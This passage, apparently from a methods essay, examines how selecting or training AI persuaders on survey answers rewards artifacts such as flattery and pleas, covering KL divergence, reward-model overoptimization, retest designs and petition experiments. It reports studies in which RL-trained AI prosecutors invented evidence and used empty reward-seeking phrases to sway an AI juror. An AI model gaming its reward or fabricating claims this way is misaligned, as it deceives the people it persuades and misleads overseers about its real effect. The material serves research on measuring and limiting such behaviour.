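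A researcher could help tell these apart by counting how often the chosen replies and the rejected drafts each contain flattery, requests, or the wording of the survey question. Outsiders can't do this because the conversation logs are private to protect participants.

Many participants also had a good idea of what the study was about. The three studies had 76,977 participations from only 42,357 people, so about 45% of the participations came from someone who had taken part before. Each study's debriefing explained that the researchers wanted to know whether AI could change people's political views. The effect of knowing this cancels out of the comparison between chatbots if it is the same after every chatbot.

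The researchers contacted participants from the first study again after a month and found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. This is good evidence that much of the average effect was genuine. However, that study didn't use a reward model to choose replies, so the follow-up can't show whether the additional 2.32 points would have lasted.

### Measuring best-of-n and training on one scale

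Researchers often measure optimization pressure by KL divergence, which expresses how far the chatbot's new distribution of replies, $\pi$, has moved from the original one, $\pi_0$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The sum runs over all possible replies $y$. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. If $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ are the same, the divergence is zero.

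For best-of-n, the formula is simple. Let $u$ again be a reply's score percentile, here among the original replies. Originally $u$ is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, so its density is 1. The best of $n$ has density $n u^{n-1}$. Putting this into the definition gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This is 1.57 nats for the best of 12 and 2.05 nats for the best of 20. If different replies can tie or the same draft can come up twice, the true figure is lower.

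The reward model chose again at every turn, though, and a conversation's divergence is the sum of the divergences at each turn. Seven choices from 20 drafts can add up to $7 \times 2.05 \approx 14.3$ nats. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) also predicts that the divergence grows in proportion to the number of choices when a text is selected block by block. Reaching 14.3 nats with a single choice would take about 4.5 million complete conversations, so choosing reply by reply applies a lot of selection pressure with far fewer drafts.

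The figure of 14.3 nats is an upper bound. Researchers usually report upper bounds because the exact divergence of repeated selection is hard to measure. For example, *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) gives an upper bound of 27.7 nats for repeatedly choosing the best of 16 continuations within one answer.

A large divergence doesn't have to mean a large effect on people either. If 20 drafts make the same argument in slightly different words, always choosing the one with the highest score still gives a divergence of about 2 nats, but readers will hardly notice the difference. The commercial models' small gains may be an example of this.

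If scores are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, no method can raise the average score by more than $s\sqrt{2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. The table compares this limit with best-of-n.

| Method | KL (nats) | Gain in standard deviations | Highest possible gain at that KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 12 | 1.57 | 1.63 | 1.77 |
| Best of 20 | 2.05 | 1.87 | 2.02 |
| Best of 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 2.69 |
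| Best of 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 |

Best-of-n is therefore close to the most efficient method possible. Reinforcement learning can reach the limit in theory. Developers usually subtract a penalty of $\lambda$ per nat of divergence from the reward, and the best possible chatbot under that rule produces reply $y$ with probability

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{\text{score}(y)/\lambda}$$

If genuine persuasion and the artifact follow independent bell curves, this raises average genuine persuasion by $\sigma_T^2/\lambda$ and the average artifact by $\sigma_A^2/\lambda$. The artifact makes up 20% of the gain, as in the running example, however small the penalty. At 14.3 nats, the gain would be 5.35 standard deviations, or about 6 percentage points, with 4.8 from genuine persuasion and 1.2 from the artifact.

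That calculation assumes that the bell curves still hold for messages the original chatbot would write about once in 20 million attempts. If artifacts have a heavier tail than genuine persuasion, they make up a larger share of measured persuasion as selection pressure increases. A reward model trained on 56,283 conversations would also have had no examples like these messages in its training data, so its errors on them may be large.

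### What reinforcement learning can find

Best-of-n sampling can make any particular reply at most $n$ times as likely. If one reply in 10,000 asks the participant for a favour, then at most one in 500 selected replies will ask for one when a reward model picks the best of 20. This limit holds however highly the reward model scores such requests, because most sets of 20 drafts won't contain one.

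Reinforcement learning has no such limit. If the chatbot happens to ask for a favour and gets a high score, training makes the request slightly more likely. The request then appears and is rewarded more often, until nearly every reply may contain it. Going from one reply in 10,000 to every reply takes $\log 10{,}000 \approx 9.2$ nats.

Training can also combine features that rarely occur together. Suppose flattery, a personal request and the exact wording of the survey question each appear in 1% of replies, independently of each other. Only one reply in a million has all three, so a set of 20 will almost never include one. Reinforcement learning can reward each feature separately and produce a chatbot that uses all three every time, with a KL divergence of about 13.8 nats from the original chatbot. The reward model may add up the three bonuses, though a real person might find the combination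 irritating.

Good arguments can spread and combine in the same way. A chatbot might learn to explain a policy clearly, answer the main objection and give a relevant example, all in one reply. Training could mostly produce better arguments or better ways of getting a high rating, depending on which are easier to discover and which raise the score more.

### When more optimization stops helping

The standard measurements of this problem come from the 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues, who trained smaller reward models on the judgements of the large one that stood in for people. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the large model's score followed

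$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the initial improvement and $\beta$ how quickly errors undo it, with different values for the two methods. Quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ under best-of-n and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ under reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n curve on up to 1,000 answers and correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000, or about 10 nats.

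Larger reward models and more training data led to better results. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the answers and to make them worse. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare how strongly different methods optimize. The 14 nats of repeated reranking may not be as risky as 14 nats of reinforcement learning, or may be riskier.

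They also considered retraining the reward model on fresh judgements during optimization. Under some simplifying assumptions, dividing the process into $k$ rounds adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final quality. Fresh judgements help because they correct the reward model's mistakes about text it hadn't seen before.

These experiments don't measure survey artifacts, because the large reward model's scores were correct by definition. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out a separate source of error, the gap between people's judgements and what they really want. In a persuasion survey, the equivalent of their "true" score is $T_i + A_i$, genuine persuasion plus the artifact. New respondents could show whether that sum has started to fall, but genuine persuasion could have peaked earlier while a growing artifact kept the sum rising. Retraining on fresh survey answers would not prevent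 this, since those answers contain the artifact too.

A newer result gives a rule for how much optimization a dataset can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, consider a reward model trained on $C$ comparisons between pairs of answers. They prove that the true gain is at most

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{D_{\mathrm{KL}},\ \log(1 + 2pC)\}}$$

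where $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality and $p$ is the fraction of answers that are relevant to a given question. Past a certain point, more optimization can't help without more data, and the useful amount of data grows very fast. Ignoring $p$, going from 56,000 comparisons to 560,000 would raise the limit by only about 10%.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with 600 to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 candidate answers per question. The square root of $\log C$ closely fitted the best results achieved ($R^2 = 0.992$ for their smallest reward model), though plain $\log C$ fitted almost as well (0.990). A large AI model supplied all the judgements, and the researchers simulated the effect of training by reweighting existing answers. They left tests with human judgements and actual training to future work.

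Survey answers are much noisier than the judgements in those tests, where 34% of the comparisons were wrong in the noisiest version. In the running example, comparing one participant's change after one message with another participant's change after a different message would rank the two messages in the wrong order about 48% of the time. Survey answers therefore probably support much less optimization than the same number of AI judgements.

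### Training on simulated respondents

Reinforcement learning needs a huge number of conversations, and paying people for all of them is expensive, so researchers have often used a second AI model to play the person being persuaded. Cheng and You took this approach in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025). One model wrote arguments, another stated its position on a seven-point scale, and the first got a higher reward when the second moved towards the side being argued for. Even a small model improved considerably, and the improvement carried over to other simulated readers. The study used people only to check the simulation, by asking 45 participants whether its changes of opinion looked reasonable.

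Several projects from 2026 also use simulated listeners. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* rewards the persuader after every turn for the change in the listener's belief. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* includes a reward term for listeners' changes of mind, and this term reduced how often listeners took back their agreement. Its plans for future work include real users.

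*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) examines what models learn from such training. An AI prosecutor argued historical criminal cases from London's Old Bailey court before an AI juror, using a fixed list of evidence. The juror began with a 10% belief that the defendant was guilty, and the prosecutor's reward was mainly the increase in that number over three rounds.

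Before training, the smaller of the two main prosecutor models raised the juror's belief by an average of 49 percentage points. After 100 training steps, the average increase was 86 points, close to the maximum of 90. The number of invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The prosecutors also began to use phrases like "I urge you to update your belief", which contain no evidence and only ask for the response that earns the reward, much like a leaflet that asks readers to change their survey answer.

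Wei and colleagues then subtracted 0.3 from the reward for every kind of misleading or coercive tactic in a conversation. This cut the number of such tactics by more than half, but the prosecutors' persuasive effect improved by only about a quarter. Telling the prosecutors which tactics were unacceptable, without changing the reward, stopped working during training. A developer using survey answers could penalise flattery and pleas in a similar way, but would first have to work out which tactics to penalise.

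Another option is to limit what reinforcement learning can change. *PersuaRL* (2026), a system for selling insurance, uses it only to decide which specialist modules to consult. The part that writes the text learns from example responses and never trains directly on the reward, so it has less chance to pick up phrases that merely score well.

An AI juror's weaknesses may be quite different from a survey participant's. False information was among the tactics most strongly associated with changes in the juror's belief, whereas telling a chatbot to make things up didn't make it more persuasive to people in the UK. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but the results give little reason to expect the same tricks to work on both. A survey participant who reads "update your belief" may ignore it, or raise their answer by a couple of points to please the researcher. A language model doesn't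 have that motive, but it is trained to follow instructions and may treat the sentence as one.

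## Retesting the winning messages

A campaign can test its winning leaflet again on new people. If it uses the same survey, the new result will be free of the luck that helped the leaflet win, but it will still include the artifact. The campaign has to measure opinions in some other way to learn anything about the artifact.

### Repeating the same survey

In the running example, a large enough retest with the same survey would on average cut the winner's lead from 5.2 to 1.5 pp, as shrinkage does. The artifact's share of the lead would rise from 6% to 20%. Unlike shrinkage, a retest gives a result for this particular leaflet and doesn't depend on assumptions about how effects vary.

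A leaflet can pass a retest even if it won because of a survey artifact. Suppose a leaflet is as persuasive as the average one but ends with a plea that adds 4 percentage points to its score. In a retest with 10,000 new people, it would again score about 4 points above average, give or take half a point, and the campaign could truthfully report that the result had replicated.

The cheapest retest is to split the original sample, as described earlier. *Cross-fitting* makes fuller use of the sample by picking a winner with one half and measuring it with the other, then swapping the halves and averaging the two results. In simulations with two options and up to 100 participants, Berman and colleagues found that cross-fitting gave the least biased estimate of the winner's own effect unless the options differed a lot (by about 0.8 standard deviations). A 1 pp difference between leaflets is only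 0.04 standard deviations on the scale used here.

With 100 similar leaflets, though, the two halves will usually have different winners. The cross-fitted average then measures how well the selection method works rather than the effect of any one leaflet. In the running example, it would be about 1.1 pp. This slightly understates the effect of the leaflet that wins in the full sample, because picking a winner using half the respondents is less accurate than using all of them.

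### Dividing respondents between search and retest

Retesting several leaflets is better than retesting only the winner, because the retest can then also correct a mistaken choice of leaflet. With 20,000 respondents, the campaign could show each of the 100 leaflets to 100 people, keep the ten with the highest scores, and show each of those to 1,000 new people. It would then pool all 1,100 answers for each finalist and print the leaflet with the highest average.

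The noise in the first round is 2.5 pp per leaflet, so only a sixth of the variance in the scores is repeatable. The finalists score 4.7 pp above average but are really only about 0.8 pp better. They still differ by about 1 pp, and the noise in the second round is only 0.8 pp, which is small enough to find one of the better finalists.

The table compares this plan with others that use the same 20,000 people. The last column shows the lead that would appear again in another large survey of the same kind. Four fifths of that lead is genuine persuasion and one fifth is artifact.

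| People per leaflet in the search | Retest | Chosen leaflet's repeatable lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | None | 1.5 |
| 100 | Top leaflet, 10,000 people | 1.1 |
| 100 | Top 5, 2,000 people each | 2.0 |
| 100 | Top 10, 1,000 people each | 2.1 |
| 100 | Top 20, 500 people each | 2.0 |

Retesting ten leaflets raises the genuine part of the lead from 1.2 to about 1.6 pp without adding respondents. The artifact also grows, from 0.3 to 0.4 pp, because the second round is better at identifying whatever raises a leaflet's survey score. With a suitable number of finalists, the total lead is still about 2.0 pp whether a quarter or three quarters of the respondents are in the retest.

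Choosing the best of ten finalists produces another winner's curse, though a smaller one. The chosen leaflet would lead by about 2.8 pp in the second round, and 0.7 pp of that would be luck. A campaign that needs an unbiased estimate can show each finalist to 800 people instead of 1,000 and use the remaining 2,000 for a final test of the chosen leaflet alone. This lowers the chosen leaflet's repeatable lead by only about 0.05 pp, and the final estimate has a standard error of about 0.6 pp.

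Cortes-Gomez, Raman and colleagues (2024), in *Data-driven Design of Randomized Control Trials with Guaranteed Treatment Effects*, study the same two-round design with a different goal. They want to guarantee that some treatment works at least this well, even if it isn't the best one. If $k$ finalists share $s_2$ respondents and answers run from 0 to 100, their guaranteed minimum is

$$\text{finalist's average answer} - 100\sqrt{\frac{k}{2 s_2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

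where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of being wrong. With $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 9.6 points for 200 people per message, 4.3 points for 1,000 and 1.4 points for 10,000. These margins are wide because they assume nothing about the answers except their range. Keeping more finalists makes it likelier that a good one is among them but widens the margin for each.

To choose $k$, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues split the first round's data in two. They rank the messages with one half and use the other to predict the guarantee for each value of $k$. In their tests, this beat the alternatives at every first-round size, and its advantage was largest when the first round was small. A fully adaptive trial, which keeps moving respondents towards the better messages, might do even better, but it is harder to run and doesn't work if each result takes months to arrive.

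A tester can also choose the split by simulation. *Optimal Sample Splitting for Observational Studies* (2026) takes the control group's answers, adds made-up effects to some outcomes, and tries different splits on many such datasets. It then applies the best split to the real data. A campaign with an archive of old tests could do the same with messages.

### Changing the instrument

A retest that changes the instrument can remove some of the artifact, but each change also affects something else.

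| Change | What it should remove | What it may leave in | What else it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking again weeks later | Courtesy towards a chatbot that has just been friendly; the effect of tiredness | The wish to match one's earlier answer; a changed understanding of the question | Real persuasion fades, and some people don't come back |
| A seemingly unrelated survey from another sender | The wish to please the original researcher | The wish to look respectable; a changed understanding of the question | It usually adds a delay and loses people |
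| New question wording | Any advantage from repeating the question's words; yes-saying, if some items are reversed | Courtesy and favours | The new question may measure a slightly different opinion |
| A costly choice, such as a donation | Agreement that people give only because it is free | A wish to please that is worth the price | It also measures willingness to act |

The follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues combined two of these changes. In September 2026, they invited back everyone who had been a target of persuasion in their four studies. The median time since the conversation was 10 months for the first two studies, 5 months for the third and 4.5 months for the fourth. Participants from the first three studies answered the same attitude questions again, so only the timing changed. Those from the fourth received a new £1 bonus and decided how much of it to give to Save the Children.

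A delayed test needs more respondents because persuasion fades. In the Levers study, around 40% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. If every leaflet's effect faded that much, the spread of genuine persuasion would shrink from 1 pp to 0.4 pp, and ranking the leaflets as accurately as in an immediate test would take about six times as many respondents. Effects may also fade at different speeds, so a leaflet that loses its lead after a month may have persuaded people briefly rather than benefited only from a survey artifact.

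Most studies tell participants the study's purpose at the end, which can spoil a follow-up survey. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, for instance, reminded everyone in the debriefing that the chatbot had been instructed to persuade them. Participants who remember that will know what the follow-up is for. Researchers can avoid this problem by postponing the full explanation until after the follow-up, if the ethics board agrees.

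The World Bank post on impact evaluation recommends conducting the survey at a different time from the programme and having someone else run it. For example, one company could send a leaflet and another could ask about the policy a few weeks later, among a dozen questions on other subjects. Respondents who don't connect the two have no reason to try to please the leaflet's author. This is probably the best way to remove demand effects while still measuring the opinion itself. It doesn't help if the leaflet has changed what people understand by "wealth", because they will understand the word the same way in the new survey.

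Rewording the survey question is much cheaper but removes less of the artifact, because respondents who want to be nice to a chatbot can do so in answering either version.

Asking people to donate money makes them less likely to agree just to be polite, but a few pence may not always be enough to prevent it. De Quidt and colleagues estimate that pleasing the experimenter was worth about as much to people in their key-pressing task as a 20% increase in pay. A donation can also miss real persuasion, since someone who now supports a wealth tax may still prefer to keep the pound.

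In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants shopped for a book with the help of a chatbot, which in some conditions promoted sponsored titles, and then decided whether to keep the book or take $1 instead. The researchers then told them the purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored, and let them decide again. The share who kept their book fell in all four chatbot conditions, and by about 5 percentage points in the conditions where the chatbot tried to persuade people.

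Some of those people may have kept the book at first to be agreeable, in which case their second choice is more honest. It's equally possible that they liked the book until they learned somebody had steered them to it. A retest after a debriefing therefore measures both persuasion and annoyance at having been persuaded, so the 5 points can't be read as the size of an artifact.

Retesting a single winner with a different instrument will expose only a large artifact. In the running example, the winner's lead would be 1.2 pp with an artifact-free instrument, compared with 1.5 pp in the original survey. Even with 10,000 people in each retest, the difference between the two results has a standard error of 0.35 pp, which is too large to detect a 0.3 pp gap. The 4 pp plea would be detectable with about 1,000 people in each.

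### Giving the winners demand cues

A tester can measure how easily people's answers to the final question shift when they learn what the researchers expect. After the message and just before the question, some respondents read that the researchers expect high support, and others read that the researchers expect low support. This cue comes after the message because seeing it first might change how people read the message. The retest includes the winning message and a few ordinary ones.

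De Quidt and colleagues call the gap between the two groups' answers *sensitivity*. If their bounding assumptions hold, the demand effect already present can't be larger than this gap. They also suggest comparing the gap across messages. Suppose the two cues move answers 5 points apart after the winning leaflet but only 3 points apart after an ordinary one. If greater sensitivity goes with a larger existing demand effect, and demand raises answers for both leaflets, then the winner's lead comes partly from demand. If the gaps are equal, the demand effects should cancel.

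With 5,000 people in each of the four groups, the difference between the gaps has a standard error of 0.7 points, so a difference of 2 points would be fairly clear. But the tester could not work out from that difference how many points to subtract from the winner's lead.

Bounds on the winner's lead are too wide to be very useful. Suppose the gap is 3 percentage points for both leaflets, each cue accounts for half of it, and the winner leads by 1.5 points. Lowering the winner's estimate and raising the ordinary leaflet's by 1.5 points each gives a lower bound of −1.5 points, and doing the reverse gives an upper bound of 4.5 points. In their 2026 review, de Quidt and colleagues say that bounding works well where concerns about demand remain. That seems fair for a 14-point treatment effect, but not for the difference between two good leaflets.

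Comparing the gaps could even mislead. If a leaflet's wording already pushes people hard to give a high rating, it may have used up most of their willingness to help, so a further hint would add little. The leaflet's sensitivity could then be low because its demand effect is large. The World Bank post also points out that if the cues have an effect, they may have created a bias that wasn't there before, and the data from everyone who saw them may be unusable for the original purpose.

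### Several checks in one election study

Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How social media creators shape mass politics*, combined several of these checks. They recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged some of them to follow five progressive-minded creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube between August and December 2024. For one group, these creators posted mostly about politics. For another, they were mostly apolitical but occasionally covered a policy issue. A comparison group followed entirely non-political creators. The main results come from participants who could earn $20 every two weeks by answering quiz questions about the videos.

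Just before the election, both groups with progressive-minded creators held more liberal policy views than the comparison group, by around 0.1 standard deviations. This difference could plausibly reflect demand effects, in which participants give the answers they think researchers want. When asked what the study was for, 73% of participants included the effect of creators on political attitudes among their answers.

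Chmel and colleagues give four reasons to think that demand effects don't explain the result. One is that participants' behaviour shifted in the same direction as their survey answers. In January, for example, the two groups favoured liberal over conservative causes in their donations by about 10 percentage points more than the comparison group did. This evidence is useful because it measures persuasion through donations rather than survey answers, though participants made the donations within the same study.

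Participants also didn't claim to have voted or protested more, though people eager to look good might have. This is weaker evidence, since someone could want to please the researchers about policy without wanting to lie about a protest.

The group with mostly apolitical creators provides a stronger check on whether participants changed their answers to help confirm the hypothesis. That would have been hard for this group, because they didn't perceive the content as political or notice a liberal shift in what they were watching. Their policy views still moved left.

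The last check used voting records to identify the 28% of participants who falsely said they had voted. The effects on their political views were nearly the same as for those who had told the truth. The World Bank post describes a similar check in an Indian study of school lessons about gender roles, which used a questionnaire to find pupils who want to look good to others. According to the post, such people may also respond differently to the treatment, so a real difference in its effect could cancel out a difference in honesty.

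Together, the checks provide good evidence that following these creators changed opinions on average, but little evidence about whether an artifact would affect which creator is chosen as most persuasive. Chmel and colleagues tested whether political views depended on which creators people had been assigned and found no clear differences ($p = 0.74$ before the election and 0.17 in January). With differences that small or that hard to measure, the top-ranked creator would rank first mostly by chance.

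### Estimating the artifact's spread with two instruments

A second instrument is more informative when the tester applies it to the whole pool of messages rather than only the winners. Message scores from two surveys of the same kind correlate partly because the surveys share an artifact, so scores from two different instruments should correlate less. The size of that drop shows how much the artifact varies from message to message.

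In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske observed that two measurements can agree merely because they use the same method. They proposed comparing that agreement with the agreement between measurements made with different methods.

Suppose a tester measures every message three times, each time with new people. The first two tests use the usual survey and the third uses another instrument, with its own artifact $B_i$. Leaving out the averages, the scores are

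$$X_i = T_i + A_i + E_i, \qquad X_i' = T_i + A_i + E_i', \qquad Y_i = T_i + B_i + E_i''$$

The *covariance* of two sets of scores is the average product of their distances from their means. It is positive if messages that do well in one test tend to do well in the other. Multiplying out $X_i$ and $X_i'$ gives $T_i^2$, $A_i^2$ and a number of mixed products. If persuasion, artifacts and noise are all unrelated, the mixed products average zero, and

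$$\mathrm{cov}(X, X') = \sigma_T^2 + \sigma_A^2, \qquad \mathrm{cov}(X, Y) = \sigma_T^2$$

Subtracting the second covariance from the first leaves $\sigma_A^2$. In the running example, the covariances are 1.25 and 1.00, so $\sigma_A^2$ is 0.25 and the artifact's spread is its square root, 0.5 pp.

The noise drops out only if the three samples contain different people. A follow-up that reaches the same respondents a month later shares the first sample's sampling error, which makes the two instruments seem to agree more than they do. The tester can avoid this by using half of the respondents for the immediate scores and the other half for the delayed ones. The tester should also use the whole pool of messages or a random subset, since choosing only high-scoring messages distorts the covariances.

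Each message's score can be quite noisy and still be useful if there are enough messages. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (2024) shows that the estimated covariance of the true effects becomes more accurate as experiments are added, even when every experiment has a poor signal. The paper addresses a similar problem, predicting a product change's long-term effect from short-term measures.

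"Enough" is a lot here. With $m$ messages and a noise variance of $\sigma_E^2$ in each score, the standard error of the estimated $\sigma_A^2$ is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{(\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_E^2)(\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + 2\sigma_E^2) + \sigma_A^4}{m - 1}}$$

With 100 messages, 200 people per test, and an equally large artifact in the second instrument, the standard error is 0.55, more than twice the 0.25 being estimated. Reducing it to half of 0.25 would take about 215 messages and 1,000 people per test, or around 645,000 respondents. Asking respondents for their opinions beforehand would reduce that to about 230,000. The archive of campaign ads had more than 500,000 respondents, so samples this large are conceivable, but they are far beyond what one campaign can afford.

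A more dangerous artifact is easier to detect. If both instruments' artifacts varied as much as genuine persuasion does, with a spread of 1 pp, a study with about 64 messages and 500 people per test would estimate $\sigma_A^2$ with a standard error half its size. This would take about 96,000 respondents, or 35,000 if they were asked their opinions beforehand. A large research group could run such a study, which would show whether artifacts make up roughly half of what message testers select for.

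The estimate will be too low if the two instruments share part of their artifacts. Suppose friendly messages get better ratings in both surveys, so that $A_i$ and $B_i$ have a covariance of 0.2. The covariance between the instruments rises from 1.0 to 1.2, and the difference shrinks to 0.05. The tester would then estimate the artifact's spread at 0.22 pp instead of the true 0.5 pp. A reworded question in the same survey probably shares most of the artifact, and a survey from another sender probably shares much less.

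Fading causes the opposite error. If only 40% of each message's persuasion is left at the follow-up, the covariance between the instruments is 0.4 instead of 1.0. The subtraction gives 0.85, and the artifact's spread appears to be 0.92 pp. A third instrument can fix this. If instruments 2 and 3 pick up fractions $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ of the persuasion that the original survey picks up, and no two of them share an artifact, then

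$$\frac{\mathrm{cov}_{12}\,\mathrm{cov}_{13}}{\mathrm{cov}_{23}} = \frac{\lambda_2\sigma_T^2 \times \lambda_3\sigma_T^2}{\lambda_2\lambda_3\sigma_T^2} = \sigma_T^2$$

With fractions of 0.4 and 0.5, the covariances are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2, which gives the correct value of 1. But this requires every message to fade in the same proportion. It also requires three instruments with unrelated artifacts, which are harder to find than two.

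### Finding where selection stops helping

The covariances describe the pool as a whole, but an artifact may matter only among the highest-scoring messages. To check, a tester can sort the messages by their original survey score, retest groups from different parts of the ranking with a second instrument, and plot the results.

If persuasion, artifact and noise all follow bell curves, the plot is a straight line. Messages that score twice as far above average in the first survey also score twice as far above average in the second, on average. Noise and artifacts make the line less steep. The plot looks quite different for the earlier example, in which one leaflet in 100 contains a plea worth 4 pp. The table shows the average genuine persuasion at each score in that example, assuming the first survey is large enough to have no noise.

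| Score above average in the first survey (pp) | Share of leaflets with a plea | Genuine persuasion above average (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 2.0 |
| 2.5 | 7% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 36% | 1.6 |
| 4 | 97% | 0.1 |
| 5 | almost 100% | 1.0 |

Genuine persuasion rises until a score of about 2.5, then falls sharply. In a pool of 1,000 leaflets, about 10 would score above 3, and they would persuade 0.7 pp better than average. The 23 or so that scored between 2 and 3 would persuade 2.1 pp better than average. If 5,000 people read leaflets from each group, sampling noise in the difference would be 0.5 pp, so the retest would probably detect the 1.4 pp gap. The campaign should then choose from the lower-scoring group, or read the top ten to see what they have in common.

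If the line merely levels off, the cause may be a ceiling on real persuasion, and more searching only wastes money.

The same data show how many messages are worth testing. Gui and colleagues derive the value of one more candidate from $Q(u)$, their curve of true quality by score percentile:

$$V(n+1) - V(n) = \int_0^1 u^n (1-u)\, dQ(u)$$

The factor $u^n(1-u)$ is largest at $u = n/(n+1)$. The value of the 101st leaflet therefore depends mostly on whether the curve is rising or falling around the 99th percentile. Gui and colleagues also prove that the plot of quality against $n$ can't have more turning points than the curve itself. If the curve rises to a single peak and then falls, the tester can stop at the first $n$ where an extra message no longer helps, because testing even more messages wouldn't improve quality either.

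They show such a reversal using 256 AI answers to each of 500 maths problems. One reward model chose well from up to 64 answers when given the question. When given only the answers, it chose correctly most often with four candidates, and about 6 percentage points less often with 256.

To avoid mistaking noise for a turn, Gui and colleagues use half of their data to choose the limit on $n$ and the other half to check that the limit helps. A campaign can do the same with its second survey, but this guards only against noise. If the second survey has its own artifact, a campaign that keeps adjusting its search to do well on that survey will start selecting for that artifact. A third survey instrument, used only at the end, would help catch this.

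A developer training an AI system can save a copy at regular intervals and plot each copy's results on the second instrument against the amount of training. As with small pools of messages, a curve that is still rising could fall later.

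## Whether survey winners also win on other outcomes

Nobody has tried the two-instrument method on a large pool of competing messages. But several experiments have measured AI persuasion both with opinion questions and by another measure, such as signatures or donations. Most of them compare broad strategies, or compare AI with human persuaders, so they are more informative about large differences than about the small differences between two good leaflets.

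### Asking for real signatures

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI chatbots encourage 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on topics such as nuclear weapons, pig farming and child poverty. The first experiment had 8,000 participants and the second had 9,950, so some people took part in both.

After chatting for about seven minutes, participants rated their support for the petition and for the organisation behind it on seven-point scales. They could then sign the petition on a separate website. The researchers counted a signature only if the participant entered their name and email address, agreed to receive updates from the organisation and submitted the form. About a fifth of participants were in a control group that chatted about a neutral topic, such as recycling, and then had the same chance to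 sign.

On average, talking to a persuasive chatbot changed people's behaviour as well as their survey answers. It raised the signing rate by 12.8 pp in the first experiment and 19.7 pp in the second. In the first experiment, participants also gave the organisation an extra 8p on average from a bonus of between 50p and £4. They were 11.3 pp more likely to let the organisation keep the money they had raised when they could switch it to GiveWell, an independent charity evaluator.

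The rankings on the two kinds of outcome hardly matched, though. The first experiment tested five AI models with three kinds of instructions each. Across these 15 conditions, the correlation between the effect on petition support and the effect on signing was 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18.

Telling the chatbot to provide facts and evidence about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures, with an effect of 16.2 percentage points. A combined strategy that let the chatbot choose from all the others had the largest effect on signatures, at 23.7 points, followed by helping people plan when and how they would act, at 21.2 points. A campaign that tested these strategies with opinion questions might well have picked the information strategy, and would then have collected fewer signatures,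 on average, than if it had picked a strategy at random.

Some of the gap between 16.2 and 23.7 percentage points is luck, because those are the lowest and highest of eight noisy estimates. The researchers' test for differences between strategies gave a statistic of 22.4, when chance alone would give about 7. That implies a reliability of $1 - 7/22.4 \approx 0.69$. Shrinking both estimates towards the average gives about 17 and 22.5 points, so a repeat of the experiment would probably find a gap of about 5 points instead of 7.5.

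### Changing minds and mobilizing supporters

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that changing people's minds and getting them to act are different processes. Facts may persuade someone who is unconvinced, while someone who already agrees has enough reasons and may only need a prompt to act. In line with this, attitudes changed mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while signing rose mostly among people who did. A check suggested that this pattern wasn't simply due to supporters already being near the top of the attitude scale.

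Participants' reports of how much they had learned also fit the explanation. Attitudes changed more in conditions where participants said they had learned more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments. The correlations between reported learning and signing were −0.15 and −0.16, both indistinguishable from zero.

A survey artifact could produce some of the same pattern. Someone who dislikes a petition can politely move from 3 to 4 on a seven-point scale but is unlikely to sign it. People who want to be agreeable may also say they learned a lot, which would strengthen the correlation between learning and attitude change.

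Mobilization is still the more natural explanation for the signing results, since many people support a cause but do nothing about it until somebody asks. That explanation leaves open how much of the attitude change was genuine, because a strategy could win the survey through good arguments, or only because respondents were being polite, and lose on signatures in either case.

For the same reason, the two-instrument method doesn't work here. The method requires both instruments to measure the same opinion, but signing also depends on willingness to act. A strategy could change more minds than its rivals and still collect fewer signatures. A correlation near zero therefore wouldn't show that all the differences in attitude scores were artifact, as the method would imply.

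The task may also have weakened the link. All the chatbots in the treatment groups were told to get a signature, so any change in attitudes was a by-product. Chatbots told to change people's opinions might rank differently on both outcomes.

### How much the correlations can show

Both correlations are imprecise because the first experiment had only 15 conditions and the second only eight. The approximate 95% interval runs from −0.47 to 0.55 for the first and from −0.60 to 0.79 for the second. The results are therefore compatible with attitude scores being either a fairly good guide to signing or a misleading one.

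Sampling noise also pulls correlations towards zero. If $R$ is the reliability of each set of estimates, then approximately

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_{\text{attitude}} \times R_{\text{signing}}}$$

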